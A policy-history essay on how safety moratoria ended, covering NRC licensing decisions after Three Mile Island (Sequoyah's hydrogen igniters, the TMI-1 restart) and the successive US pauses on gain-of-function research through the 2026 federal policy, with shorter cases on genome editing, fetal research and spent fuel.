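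How much hydrogen the building could survive without them depended on how much pressure its steel could take. The slides give estimates of the pressure at which the steel would begin to deform permanently, ranging from 27 to 36 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The lowest came from consultants who assumed that the stiffening ribs added little strength and that the steel was only as strong as the code required. Steel can deform without breaking, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Sequoyah Nuclear Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (1980), a letter of 8 September to the NRC's chairman, put the pressure the building could take without structural failure at 45 pounds or more, after independent estimates by TVA, the NRC's staff, consultants and the committee's own subcommittee.

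Based on that figure, the committee thought the building could withstand the burning of all the hydrogen produced when about 20 per cent of the reactor's zirconium reacts, provided the gas had spread evenly. Above about 30 per cent, hydrogen control might be necessary to keep the building intact. In a full meltdown, hydrogen control alone could not guarantee that the building would survive. Later examination of the wrecked core at TMI-2 showed that about 45 per cent of its zirconium had reacted, so the containment building at Sequoyah might well have failed in the same accident without working igniters.

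Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, had asked the committee whether it was reasonably persuaded that igniters would work. It answered that, on preliminary information, the system "may provide a good capability", but nobody had established how much hydrogen the air had to contain before a given type of glow plug would light it reliably. The committee also had a good argument that did not depend on the tests. A stray spark will sooner or later ignite the hydrogen in a wrecked reactor building, and adding igniters can only increase the number of ignitions, so each burn should on average be smaller. The committee still wanted the test results before anyone concluded that the system met its objectives.

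The committee saw no need to delay the licence in the meantime. It thought that additional hydrogen control would be prudent, and that TVA and others should finish the studies before ice-condenser plants had run for more than a few additional reactor-years. In a third supplement that September, the NRC reported that its staff were still reviewing TVA's 2 September safety report on the igniters. The commissioners approved the licence on 16 September.

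The NRC attached three conditions about hydrogen to the licence. By 31 January 1981, TVA had to show, by testing and analysis, that the interim system would protect the containment building with reasonable assurance. To operate beyond 31 January 1982, it needed the Commission's confirmation that an adequate system was in place. It also had to continue its research and submit quarterly reports. The same licence contains a finding of "reasonable assurance" that TVA could run the plant without endangering the public. The NRC therefore made that finding four and a half months before the deadline for the first condition.

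Both positions can be right if a bad accident is unlikely enough in so short a time. Suppose a given reactor had one chance in 500 each year of an accident producing as much hydrogen as TMI-2. The chance of one between the licence and the first deadline would then be about one in 1,300. Someone might well accept that risk for a large amount of electricity. But the argument depends on TVA and the NRC keeping to the dates, and on an accident rate that experts were still disputing, as the quarrel over the Rasmussen study showed.

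The first deadline was more or less met. On 9 February 1981, Schwencer (1981), in *Issuance of Amendment No. 2 to Facility Operating License No. DPR-77*, informed TVA that the staff considered the condition satisfied. The system now had 32 igniters, and at least 31 had to work. TVA had to test them by switching them on about every three months. If the system failed, TVA had seven days to repair it before having to take the reactor off power. The NRC's reviewers also wanted more work on whether essential equipment inside the building would survive the burns, and added tests of selected equipment to TVA's research programme.

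In a note dated the same day as the amendment, a reviewer warned that hydrogen might detonate in the space above the ice and recommended removing igniters, according to a list of documents held by the NRC. Detonation is more violent than burning, and an igniter could set one off if the gas around it was already rich in hydrogen. The staff could have been right despite the warning, since igniters elsewhere in the building might burn off the gas before enough built up to detonate. But specialists still disagreed about a basic feature of the design five months after the plant got its full-power licence.

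The second date, the deadline for an adequate system, is harder to reconcile with what followed. In December 1982, more than ten months after it, Shewmon (1982), who chaired the advisory committee, was still commenting on the permanent igniters as TVA "presently proposed" them. The plant had some protection from its interim igniters. Shewmon pointed out that the permanent system would run on outside power or the emergency diesel generators, so it would fail in a station blackout, when both are lost. A blackout also stops the pumps that cool the core, so it is one of the accidents in which a plant is most likely to need igniters.

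The concern persisted. *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Potential Improvements for Ice Condenser Containments*, a later study that used Sequoyah to estimate the effect on risk, calculated that highly detonable mixtures of gas were likely to form around the ice during a blackout. Backup power for the igniters and fans would reduce the danger substantially without removing it. The study also proposed more igniters in the ice condenser and the space beneath it, which then had none. TVA's interim plan of 1980 had put five in that space. In the early 2000s the NRC opened Generic Issue 189 to consider again whether igniters at plants like Sequoyah needed backup power.

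The reasons for relying on the igniters also shifted. In September 1983 the NRC was about to let TVA test fewer of them every 18 months, reasoning that they were reliable and long-lived. In an internal note, *Sequoyah 1 Amdts* (1983), a staff member objected that this was "not the story we told the Commission" when the condition went into the licence. He may have misremembered, and three years of testing could have given the staff a new reason for confidence, but he wanted them to say so if it had.

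### How long the rest stayed open

Work on some other items went much faster than work on hydrogen. The NRC's record of generic issues, NUREG-0933, divides the item on the 1979 bulletins into 28 parts. The NRC had completed several of these parts, or found that other items covered them, before it published the Action Plan in May 1980. These were mostly instructions to read, check and review, which owners could carry out without waiting for equipment.

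Requirements that called for new rules took years. The NRC first applied the post-accident requirements through policy statements and the conditions of individual licences. In 1981 its staff asked the commissioners to publish a proposal to write them into regulation (Dircks, 1981, *Proposed Rule Related to TMI-2 Requirements for Operating License Applications*). A rule on hydrogen control for ice-condenser plants followed only in January 1985, almost six years after the accident. Ten years after the accident, an NRC report on its response to the President's commission still had a category for incomplete actions.

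In 1996 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, charged that the NRC had left high-priority safety issues unresolved for nearly twenty years. That period began slightly before Three Mile Island, so the complaint covered the NRC's general habit of leaving issues open, not only the Action Plan. The NRC holds that an open issue does not make a plant unsafe to run, because its staff assess whether the plant can keep operating in the meantime. In February 1981, for example, they concluded that the Sequoyah reactor could continue to operate safely while work on hydrogen went on.

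Counting open items exaggerates the danger, because an issue can stay open on paper long after owners have dealt with the worst of it, and some of the most important changes after the accident, such as better training, came early. But the staff's answer depends on their reason for thinking the interim risk is small, and that reason gets weaker the longer the delay lasts. If their estimate is off by a factor of ten, the error would matter little over four months but a great deal over twenty years at a hundred reactors.

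Licensing the plant also shifted the burden of acting from TVA to the NRC. While licensing was paused, TVA had a finished plant it could not use and a strong reason to give the NRC what it wanted. Once the plant was running, the NRC had to be willing to shut it down to enforce a deadline. The licence gave the commissioners that power, but using it would have cost TVA money and reduced its customers' electricity supply, so moving the deadline was always going to be easier.

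### The undamaged reactor

The NRC treated Three Mile Island's first unit, TMI-1, differently from other reactors. It already had a licence, so the pause on new ones did not affect it, but it had been shut for refuelling when the accident wrecked TMI-2. In July 1979 the Commission ordered TMI-1 to stay shut, and in August it ordered a formal hearing on whether, and on what terms, the owner could restart it. TMI-1 did not run again until October 1985.

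The hazard hardly explains the difference. Babcock & Wilcox, which built TMI-1, had also built several other reactors of similar design. Their owners shut most of them for changes in the spring of 1979 and restarted them within months. TMI-1 differed because the company responsible for the accident ran it, and because it stood next to a damaged reactor that still had to be cleaned up, among people who had just fled the accident.

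The August order set a more exact exit criterion than the general pause had at that stage. The owner had to complete a list of short-term actions before restarting and show reasonable progress on a list of long-term ones. Restart therefore did not require every long-term fix to be complete, and neither did full power at Sequoyah. A licensing board would hear evidence on whether the listed actions were necessary and sufficient, and on whether the company's management was competent. Unlike an NRC staff review, the hearing allowed opponents to call witnesses and question the company's.

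The hearing began in October 1980 and proved useful in 1981, when the NRC discovered that operators at TMI-1 had cheated in their licensing examinations. The examinations were supposed to show that the company had retrained its staff, which was the main improvement it could offer. The board reopened the hearing, and a special master who took evidence on the cheating judged the company more harshly than the board did. In July 1982 the board nevertheless supported restart, with further conditions.

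In 1984 Metropolitan Edison, which had operated both reactors in 1979, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over falsified leak tests at TMI-2 before the accident. By then a new subsidiary of the same parent company was running TMI-1, but opponents of the restart argued that the people and habits had not changed enough. In February 1985 the Commission decided that it needed no hearings beyond those already under way, and on 29 May it voted four to one to allow the restart. Court challenges delayed the restart until October.

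In one respect, the ending at TMI-1 was clearly more evidential than the one at Sequoyah. At Sequoyah the NRC relied mostly on documents from TVA and the judgement of its own staff and advisers, and it took the training programme largely on trust. At TMI-1 people with a reason to look for faults spent years examining whether the retraining was real, and part of it turned out not to be. Their scrutiny produced evidence about a protective measure, the competence of operators. Evidence of this kind was what the general pause had most lacked, given how much of the improvement in 1980 depended on training.

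The hearing added less about the hazard. The board considered the plant's design and the changes to it, but the main facts about how a small leak could destroy a core came from the investigations of 1979 and early 1980, which were available to everyone. The commissioners decided when the shutdown would end by voting that they had heard enough, not because the evidence had settled the question. One commissioner and many local residents thought they had not heard enough. In a non-binding referendum in 1982, voters in three nearby counties had opposed the restart by about two to one.

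The rules of the hearing also excluded what many residents cared about most. A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that restarting the reactor would cause severe psychological distress in people who had lived through the accident, and that environmental law required the NRC to consider this. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRC did not have to. A hearing can examine a company's claims far more thoroughly than a staff review can, but it can consider only the claims allowed by law and by the order that established it.

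Corrosion also damaged the plant while it stood idle. In November 1981 the owner found cracked tubes in its steam generators, which keep radioactive water from the reactor separate from the water that drives the turbine. Workers had to repair thousands of tubes before the plant could restart, so some of the six years went on fixing damage that occurred after the Commission ordered the reactor to stay shut.

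## How the pauses on gain-of-function research ended

Scientists or governments have paused gain-of-function research three times since 2012, and the third pause was still in force in mid-November 2026. Officials who paused the work had to judge the risk of an accident that may never have happened, in which a virus that scientists have made more dangerous escapes from a laboratory and starts a pandemic. The NRC, by contrast, could study a damaged reactor after Three Mile Island.

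### The voluntary pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. By late 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In January 2012, both men joined other researchers in announcing a 60-day halt to this work. The group wanted time to explain the work's benefits and their precautions, and to let governments review their policies.

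A year later, the researchers declared the halt over in a letter in *Nature* and *Science*. They wrote that they had explained the benefits of the work and described the precautions, that the World Health Organization had issued safety advice for laboratories doing it, and that authorities in several countries had reviewed the conditions for it. They judged that the halt had achieved its aims in some countries and nearly achieved them in others.

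Most of the list is procedural. The safety advice could protect people where laboratories followed it, but nothing on the list is a finding about what the virus would do to people. One such finding had come out during the year, when Fouchier said that ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died of it. This was only partly reassuring, because a virus much milder than natural H5N1 could still kill millions of people if it spread as easily as ordinary flu. The finding helped persuade American advisers to drop their objections to publishing the research, but the researchers did not give it as a reason for resuming.

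The researchers did not claim that every country had new rules. Canada had introduced some in 2012, when its public health agency required the highest level of containment for H5N1 viruses altered to spread between mammals. The researchers thought the next level down was enough with extra precautions. The United States had not yet decided what to require, so the researchers told colleagues who worked there, or elsewhere with American money, to keep waiting.

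*Regulating Dangerous Research* (Yandell) dates the new American policies to 21 February, about a month after the halt ended. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) reports that scientists who wanted federal money for work on H5N1 or 14 other dangerous agents faced new requirements, though some advocates of tougher oversight were unhappy with them. Work with American money therefore had to wait for a procedural settlement. Elsewhere, scientists could resume as soon as their own governments and institutions approved, and the letter described doing so as a public-health responsibility.

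### The funding pause of 2014

The American settlement lasted twenty months. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Someone clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. These incidents showed that containment could fail in some of the country's best-equipped laboratories, though none involved an enhanced virus. The government began the funding pause that October.

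The pause was less complete than its announcement suggested. An agency head could make an exception for research that public health or national security urgently needed. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had since made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half the halted projects could therefore resume before any new policy existed. Some of these exceptions had reasonable grounds, since MERS was infecting people at the time and researchers wanted better animal models for testing treatments.

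For the other projects, the pause would last until the deliberative process produced a new policy. Berg's committee had made the end of its 1974 moratorium depend on a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate ways to prevent spread, but this pause could end without either. The government did ask for an assessment of the risks and benefits as part of the process. But it did not say what the assessment had to show before funding could resume, or what it would do if the assessment showed that the work was too dangerous.

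### The Gryphon assessment

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits of the research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, would then use the assessment to advise the government.

Experts already disagreed about the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working for a year on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with precautions like those in his own laboratory, such an accident would be expected only once in tens of billions of years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Lipsitch and Inglesby based theirs on infections in American high-containment laboratories generally, while Fouchier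 lowered his to account for each extra precaution in his laboratory.

Gryphon finished its report of more than a thousand pages in the spring of 2016. Its analysts concluded that nobody knew enough about how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, or what those mistakes lead to, to predict how often accidents would infect someone, so they did not choose between these estimates. They mostly estimated relative risk, meaning how much more likely or more deadly a pandemic would be if the escaped virus were enhanced rather than natural. They estimated that only a small minority of laboratory infections would start an outbreak, and only a small minority of those outbreaks would become global. Enhancement could matter a great deal for the SARS and MERS viruses, because health authorities can usually contain the natural versions but might not contain one that spread more easily.

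Relative risk is useful for deciding which experiments need the most care, but it cannot show whether any of them is safe enough. Suppose an enhanced virus is ten times as likely as its natural parent to cause a pandemic after an accident. If work on the natural virus has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a pandemic each year, work on the enhanced version is still a negligible danger. If the chance for the natural virus is one in a thousand, the chance for the enhanced one is one in a hundred, which few people would accept. Gryphon's main biosafety estimates were compatible with either case.

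Lipsitch and Inglesby had called for a quantitative comparison of risks and benefits. Gryphon did not supply one, because it described the benefits in words. An official could read that a line of research might improve the choice of vaccine strains and that it raised the relative risk of a pandemic by some factor, but had no common unit for comparing the two. How alarming the results look also depends on what they are compared with. An enhanced virus may seem unremarkable next to the most dangerous natural strains, even if the better comparison is with a safer experiment that would answer the same question.

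The consultants do not deserve all the blame for the missing figures on human error. Researchers can study such error by recording accidents and near misses in ordinary laboratories, without enhancing any virus. As with the survival of *E. coli* outside the laboratory in 1975, they could have started to fill this gap during the pause. Three years might have been enough for a useful start, but no such study was required before the research could resume.

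### From the assessment to a review panel

In May 2016 the NSABB advised the government that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks large enough to need extra oversight, namely work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended that a panel with varied expertise review such projects before anyone funded them, and said that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. The assessment had some influence on this advice, because the board used it to distinguish the more worrying experiments from the rest.

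The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned this advice into guidance on 9 January 2017, eleven days before a new president took office. A department that set up a review process along these lines could lift the pause for its own funding. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did so eleven months later, on 19 December, when it issued the Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens, usually called P3CO. NIH lifted the pause the same day. Its notice cited the completed process and the new framework, and mentioned no finding about the hazard.

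No number from Gryphon's report became a condition for resuming. The framework set no maximum probability of escape or limit on expected deaths. It relied on words such as "likely" and "highly", and on a judgment of whether the risks were "justified".

Suppose a virologist asks the NIH in 2018 to fund research that might make a bird flu virus more transmissible. Outside scientists first score the proposal on its merits. If they notice that it might produce an enhanced pathogen, an NIH official notes this, but the reviewers must not let it affect the score. NIH staff then decide whether the framework covers the project. If they think it does, they send it to an HHS panel whose members include experts in biosafety, security, law and ethics.

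The panel considers eight criteria, which HHS lists on its page about the framework. For example, the research must have no equally effective alternative that poses less risk, the laboratory must have shown that it can work safely and respond to accidents, and the potential benefits to society must justify the risks. The panel then makes a recommendation, which can include changes to the experiments, and the funding agency decides. The criteria are sensible, and the one about alternatives could reduce the risk even if nobody knew how large it was. But to judge whether the benefits justified the risks, panel members needed roughly the estimate that Gryphon had been unable to give them.

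The definition of the work also changed between the pause and the resumption. The pause had covered research that might make a virus either more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, while the panel would review only work on pathogens likely to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible in people. The settlement therefore required no new review for some of the work that the government had halted. For example, a project that made a flu virus deadlier in mice without helping it to spread could have fallen under the pause in 2014 and then resumed in 2018 without the panel's review. The framework was broader than the pause in one respect, because it applied to any enhanced pathogen and not only to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

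Klotz and Koblentz, members of a scientists' working group on biological weapons and security, thought the new principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

### Three projects

HHS lists only three projects that its panel reviewed under the framework.

Two of the projects had won NIH approval in 2013. The pause then halted them, and the researchers used the money for other work under the same grants. In 2018 the funding agency sent both projects to the review panel, which accepted them with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The panel also concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that pays for most research on dangerous viruses, released the money in 2019. *Science* reported that the grants belonged to Kawaoka's and Fouchier's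 laboratories, whose work had led to the first pause. The government had not announced the decisions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby publicly objected to the secrecy.

The panel received the third project in 2019. It accepted part of the enhancement work with extra precautions, but NIAID decided to fund approaches that did not involve enhanced pathogens instead.

According to this record, the panel never rejected a project outright, but it did change what researchers were allowed to do. One of the three projects went ahead without its most worrying part, though NIAID made that decision and was stricter than the panel had advised. Three cases are too few to show whether the panel would have refused a really bad proposal.

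Critics of the NIH think the number is low because the agency did not refer enough projects. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University molecular biologist, has argued that the framework had little effect in practice because the panel could review only the projects that funding officials chose to send it. Those officials had already judged the research worth funding. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had not given funding officials clear criteria for when research was "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen.

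The best-known example is a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. NIAID decided that the project fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that in one experiment mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. These viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic. The case shows how much depended on a prediction officials made before the experiment. Not knowing whether a virus can infect people may be a reason for more review.

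Defenders of the framework can argue that the number, three projects, is low because the category is small. The NSABB had said in 2016 that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight. Some scientists may also have redesigned or abandoned their work to avoid a long review, so the framework may have reduced the risk in ways that don't appear in the panel's records. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of the NIH's science policy office, told a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. She was describing the whole body of laws, policies and guidelines, not only the HHS panel.

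The count fits both readings. Choosing between them would require knowing how many proposals NIH staff considered sending to the panel but held back, and why. Collins's figures narrow the question a little. Of the 21 halted projects, ten were exempted and eleven were still on hold. Only two of the paused projects ever came before the panel. The rest may have ended, changed direction or fallen outside the narrower definition. In any of these cases, the panel had little to do with how most of the halted projects were settled.

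In March 2023 the NSABB itself recommended widening the definition. In May 2024 the White House published stricter rules, which agencies were to apply from 6 May 2025. The rules covered more experiments than the 2017 framework but fewer than many scientists had feared. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies. Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get details about the risky projects.

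### The pause of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, one day before those rules took effect, President Trump signed the order that began the third pause. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with "insufficient levels of oversight". According to Akin's *Trump Executive Order Tracker*, the order required agencies to suspend federally funded research of this kind at least until the director of OSTP completed a new policy. The director had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 rules.

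The condition for ending the pause was again procedural, but the pause was harsher than the one in 2014. Two days after the order, NIH announced that it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and that it intended to suspend existing funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June, NIH said it would terminate such projects if foreign institutions conducted them in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight.

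Officials then disagreed about which projects the order covered. NIAID staff listed the projects that might meet the definition, then removed some they judged did not. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and had the full list paused, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Under the 2017 framework, staff like these had used the same kind of judgement to decide which projects the HHS panel saw, but their superiors now treated it as a breach of the order.

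Pausing every project on the list made it less likely that a dangerous one would be missed, but at the risk of stopping harmless ones. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to the NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations (ASM, 2025). The organisations were alarmed that the NIH had suspended dozens of grants, including research they considered essential to public health, and warned that the country would be less able to develop treatments and diagnostic tests.

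The replacement policy came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July. It defines the "dangerous" research that agencies may no longer fund by seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or evade immunity, and recreating one that has died out. The ban covers research that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of causing one of these outcomes. "Potential" cases, which might lead to such an outcome, can still receive funding after review.

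| | HHS framework of 2017 | Government-wide policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the work | A panel at HHS, for HHS funding only | One review body for all federal funding agencies |
| Who decides what the reviewers see | The agency that wants to fund the project | The researcher attests in writing, the institution certifies the application, and the agency checks |
| Check on missed projects | Left largely to the funding agency | The review body may audit up to a quarter of negative attestations each year |
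| What happens to clearly dangerous work | The agency may fund it if the panel finds the risks justified | The agency may not fund it |

The third row addresses the complaint that the old panel saw only three projects. A researcher who wrongly attests that her work is harmless now risks an audit, and she or her institution can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. It is less independent than its official name, the "independent third-party review body", suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. All members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest.

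The change in the last row means that the pause can end without the same experiments resuming. Suppose the NIH suspended a virologist's grant in 2025 as a potential case of dangerous gain-of-function research. To get it back, she and a committee at her university have to write a full assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. In 2018 the plan could have described how she would do an enhancement experiment safely. Under the 2026 policy it has to describe how she will change the experiment so that it does not produce a dangerous result. If the reviewers still see a substantial risk of one, better containment will not get the project approved, so the pause has become a ban for work like this. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such experiments, interprets the policy as prohibiting studies like Fouchier's and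 Kawaoka's. The researchers who did those studies had considered it a duty to resume them in 2013.

How much else the ban covers depends on how reviewers distinguish a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result from a result that "could potentially" occur. The policy sets no probability for either. It defines "potential" for an outcome as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of experts, a standard that two careful experts could easily apply differently. In a footnote, officials say that some of the research will help develop medical products and that this benefit should be weighed against the possible harm, so one reviewer might allow a useful experiment that another would consider forbidden.

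Scientists on both sides of the older argument noticed that the policy was vague. Lipsitch said that "the error bars" for how agencies might apply it ran from too permissive to too restrictive, according to Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe rather than risk prohibiting it.

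### Where the third pause stands

The suspension continued after the policy was completed, although the 2025 order had named completion as the earliest point at which it might end. Officials also required that agencies issue guidance on how they will apply the policy and that the review mechanisms be in place. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to lift the suspension as soon as both conditions were met and to process the flagged projects under the new rules.

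This procedural condition is better than the 2017 one because it requires a working review body as well as a document describing one, but it is unclear when officials have to meet it. Funding agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. Elsewhere, the same policy gives department heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own guidance. Universities also have 180 days to set up their review committees, and none can send a potential case to a funding agency until its procedures are ready. Some projects could therefore stay on hold after the suspension has formally ended.

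In mid-November 2026 the flagged projects were still paused. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, described the research as paused until the NIH set its own requirements, and listed none. The 120-day deadline was a day away. By then the suspension had lasted more than eighteen months, about half as long as the pause of 2014 to 2017.

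### An open question or a change of politics

One explanation for the renewed pause is that the 2017 settlement never dealt with the hazard. Officials had resumed funding without knowing how often laboratory accidents infect people, and estimates of the pandemic risk differed by a factor of more than a million. Nobody had proved the critics wrong, so they had good reason to keep objecting. Lipsitch's record supports this explanation. He argued for tighter control in 2014, largely approved of the Biden administration's 2024 policy, and, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, cautiously supported Trump's order in 2025. His position stayed much the same under presidents of both parties, as one would expect if he was responding to a risk that remained unmeasured.

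The timing of Trump's order is easier to explain by politics than by new safety evidence. The 2024 rules had not yet taken effect when he ordered their replacement, so nobody could have known how well they worked. The order's wording is partisan, and Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* connects the order to the president's claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about that claim, and those that favoured it mostly did so with low confidence. Even if the claim is true, the escaped virus may have been a natural one that researchers had collected. That would be an argument for better containment, but we would learn less from it about enhancement.

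Besides changing the politics, COVID-19 showed how much damage a new respiratory virus can do in a modern economy and how slowly governments respond to one. Specialists who knew about the influenza pandemic of 1918 could have predicted much of this, but COVID-19 made it harder for everyone else to dismiss a small probability of another pandemic. It provided evidence about how severe a pandemic could be, but did not change the estimates of how likely a laboratory is to cause one, which was the figure missing in 2016.

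Both explanations seem partly right. The unresolved hazard explains why the settlement could be reopened, and politics explains why that happened in May 2025 and took the form of a suspension. The history of recombinant DNA research partly supports this view. Presidents and parties changed there too, but no government restored the general moratorium of 1974, and by the 1990s anyone who wanted to would have had to argue against a record of millions of uneventful experiments. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has ever seriously blamed recombinant DNA research for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, and such an accusation might have undone even a well-founded settlement.

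If HHS had used part of the first pause to measure how often workers in high-containment laboratories become infected, and had resumed funding because the rate was low, the 2025 order would have had to dispute that rate. Instead, it only had to call the oversight insufficient, and defenders of the research had no measurement to cite in response. The 2026 policy directs OSTP to review the rules at least every four years in light of new risks, but it does not require anyone to measure the infection rate.

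## Whether other moratoria fit the pattern

In all three main cases, work resumed under new rules before anyone had shown that the feared harm was unlikely. But three cases are too few to establish a general rule about moratoria, and these three are a biased sample, since they became well known partly because people were still arguing about the hazard when work resumed.

### Which pauses people remember

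Historians and critics tend to write about moratoria whose endings people disputed, and people are more likely to dispute an ending if nobody has answered the safety question. They rarely write about cases where a regulator stops something for ten days, counts the injuries and lets it start again. A sample of famous moratoria will therefore include many procedural settlements, even if most pauses end on evidence.

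A study of how moratoria ended also leaves out those that never did, so it could give the false impression that moratoria always end. The missing cases are those where tests confirmed the hazard, or where people had moral objections that no safety result could answer.

Leaving out moratoria that became bans makes evidence look less important than it is. Suppose governments pause ten technologies. In four cases, tests confirm the danger and the pause becomes a ban. In the other six, the tests are inconclusive and officials let the work resume under new rules. A historian who studied only those six would find that evidence never decided the outcome, although it did in four of the ten cases.

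A list of lifted moratoria would omit pauses that never ended, such as the one on RotaShield, a vaccine that protected babies against a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In July 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked doctors to put off using it until November, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated babies. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

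### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy using such editing until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. The second condition isn't about safety, and the organisers required both, whereas Berg's committee would have accepted either of its two conditions.

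In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium of perhaps five years. Under their proposal, a country could then allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed it internationally and established that its society broadly agreed. The five years passed without any such agreement. In May 2025, organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a moratorium of ten years.

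In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported that cutting a single gene in human embryos often caused them to lose much or all of the chromosome that carried it. That hazard is a good reason to keep waiting. But even perfect editing would satisfy only the first condition, safety. The second is broad agreement, and nobody has specified how to measure it, so no official can say when it has been met.

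Waiting also does most people little harm. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened, so few need editing to have a healthy child. The interests explanation would therefore also predict a long pause, so this case cannot show whether the science, the moral objection or the lack of pressure matters most.

### Fetal research and spent fuel

A moral objection does not always keep a pause going. In July 1974, the same month as Berg's letter, the National Research Act stopped US federal funding for research on living fetuses before or after an induced abortion, unless the research was meant to help the fetus survive. Congress also set up a national commission on research ethics and made the pause last until the commission made its recommendations, whatever they were.

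The commission reported in May 1975, and the government ended the pause that August by issuing regulations. The commissioners had asked for studies of how early premature babies can survive and of what fetal research had contributed to medicine. The studies helped them decide which fetuses counted as viable and judge what medicine would lose under a ban. But neither study could answer the original question of whether it is wrong to expose a fetus to risk because its mother plans to end the pregnancy. The commissioners thought such a fetus deserved the same protection as one that would be carried to term, though they disagreed about what that allowed. The new rules gave some protection by limiting the permitted risk, and they required ethical review.

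A procedural condition can also prolong a halt, as it did under the same regulations. They barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation until an ethics advisory board had reviewed the proposal. The government let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it, so no proposal could qualify until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Similarly, some departments still lack the review policy they would need to lift the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research.

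The spent-fuel pause concerned a promise that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been making for decades. In 1977 it said it would not continue to license reactors without reasonable confidence that their waste could and would be disposed of safely. The NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) reports that the agency expected an underground repository by 2007 to 2009 in its 1984 forecast, by 2025 in its 1990 forecast, and "when necessary" in its 2010 forecast. On 8 June 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the 2010 version. The judges ruled that the NRC had to examine what would happen if nobody ever built a repository, and that it had not adequately examined leaks and fires in the pools where plants keep used fuel.

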